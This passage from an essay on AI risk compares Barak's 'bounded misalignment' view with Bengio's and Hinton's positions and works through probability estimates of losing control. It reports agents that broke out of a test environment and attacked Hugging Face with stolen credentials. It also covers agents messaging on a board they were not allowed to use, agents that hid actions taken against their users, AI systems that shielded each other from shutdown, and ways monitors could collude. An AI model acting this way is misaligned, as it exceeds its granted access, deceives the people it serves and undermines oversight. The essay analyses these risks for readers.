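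He acknowledges that a good schemer might go unnoticed, so he wants developers to look for scheming throughout training, when a model might still be too clumsy to hide it. In a footnote, he adds that he hasn't defined bounded misalignment precisely or tried to justify his claim that it is the main kind in current models. The claim is an informed impression from someone who works on alignment at OpenAI, not an experimental result.

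Bounded misalignment matters for technical difficulty because it would let AI help supervise AI. If each of three monitors missed 20% of bad actions and their mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of bad actions would get past all three. If the monitors colluded, adding more would achieve nothing. Bounded misalignment would also let developers use monitors at least as capable as the AI they watch, instead of relying on weaker models that they consider safer.

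Soon after Barak's essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed an incident that seriously tests this idea. Its models had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the models were trying to solve a hacking challenge that OpenAI had set them. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and used stolen credentials to get in. This part of the incident fits Barak's account.

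The scale of the coordination is harder to reconcile with his optimism. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a METR investigation found about 700 agents had attacked the platform over six days. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to use. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports a milder case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German message board while doing a web-retrieval task.

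These cases don't quite refute Barak's argument that an AI doing one job and a monitor doing another won't conspire, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all trying to beat the same test. The experiments that Bengio cites, in which AI systems protected each other from shutdown, challenge it more directly, because a monitor with that tendency might cover for the AI it was watching. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and that in some of them the agents actively tried to hide what they had done. Misaligned AIs can apparently have limited aims and still use deception and work together, which makes monitoring harder than Barak's essay implies.

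Barak thinks developers can make misalignment shrink as AI improves, and that this will take "execution and investment rather than new discoveries". On this view, developers know roughly what to do, but they are working in a hurry and may still fail without enough funding for safeguards and checks. The summer's incidents fit this view, since better containment and monitoring might have stopped them, but they also fit Bengio's view that companies are patching a faulty design.

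Barak and Bengio can't both be fully right about where the solution lies. Scientist AI is less necessary if existing methods need only more investment, while Barak's optimism loses much of its support if patching can't keep up with more capable models. Each could also be wrong about his own preferred solution, so their shared optimism shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence that alignment is easy. Bengio acknowledges that current methods might work and wants researchers to try several approaches.

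### How people make control harder

Human conflict can also raise q, because competition rewards companies and governments for cutting corners on safety. In the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio warned that intense competition could make developers less likely to do enough work to avoid losing control. In Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton similarly links a profit-driven approach to a greater chance of both an AI takeover and misuse such as mass surveillance.

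If careful developers would have a 4% chance of losing control, developers in a race would have a 12% chance, and a race is 75% likely, then the overall chance of losing control, q, is 10%. Six of those ten percentage points come from the race. A scientist with these beliefs could reasonably call alignment fairly easy, since careful developers would probably manage it. The scientist might also describe human behaviour as the main problem without thinking that anyone would deliberately misuse AI.

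People who remove safeguards have a similar effect. If 50 groups had access to a sufficiently powerful AI, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of setting it loose, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5%. That equals Paul's q, even if every developer had aligned its AI perfectly.

Worry about what people will do can therefore accompany a low or a high q. In his April remarks, Bengio moved human risks up his ranking because he thought loss of control might be avoidable, but in his remarks about competition, he gave human failings as a reason it might not be. These views are consistent if he thinks the technical problem has a solution that companies and governments may fail to use.

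### What the published probabilities cover

Hinton's and Bengio's best-known figures measure different things, although they look similar. The table shows where each belongs in the formula and what Barak has said.

| Scientist and date | Estimate | What it covers | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | About 20% | Catastrophe from AI or from people using it | Total |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | AI wiping out humanity within 30 years | Probably q |
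| Hinton, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI taking control from people | q |
| Bengio, April 2026 | No figure | Dictatorship likelier than unintended loss of control | Ranking only |
| Barak, July 2026 | Below 50% | AI turning out very badly | Upper limit on the total |

Hinton's estimate for CBS News is the clearest, because it was about AI that becomes much smarter than people and takes over. According to Nolan, he first said that the probability was very likely between 1% and 99%, which he thought nearly all experts would accept. The estimate doesn't include a dictatorship or an engineered pandemic. If his r were 10%, his total would be between 19% and 28%.

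Hinton has also said that misuse accounts for most of the risks. If he meant that misuse is more likely than loss of control to cause a catastrophe as bad as a takeover, his total for both would have to exceed 20% at the low end of his takeover estimate and 40% at the high end. He has published no such total. He was more likely counting all the ways people could misuse AI, many of which would do serious harm without endangering humanity.

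Bengio's 2023 figure, which he gave to the Australian broadcaster ABC, covers more than rogue AI. He estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. Multiplying the three gives 20% if the second is 80%. Because the second estimate combines AI with the people who use it, we can't tell how likely he thought loss of control was.

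His April 2026 ranking can't fill the gap either. Applied to his total of 20%, it would put his chance of unintended loss of control below 10%. But he gave that total three years earlier, before his work on Scientist AI, and has not said that he still holds it. In the April interview, he told 80,000 Hours that politicians should act even if there were only a 10% chance of AI becoming a potential tool of absolute power in the coming years. He gave that figure as a level of risk that should be enough to make them act, not as a forecast.
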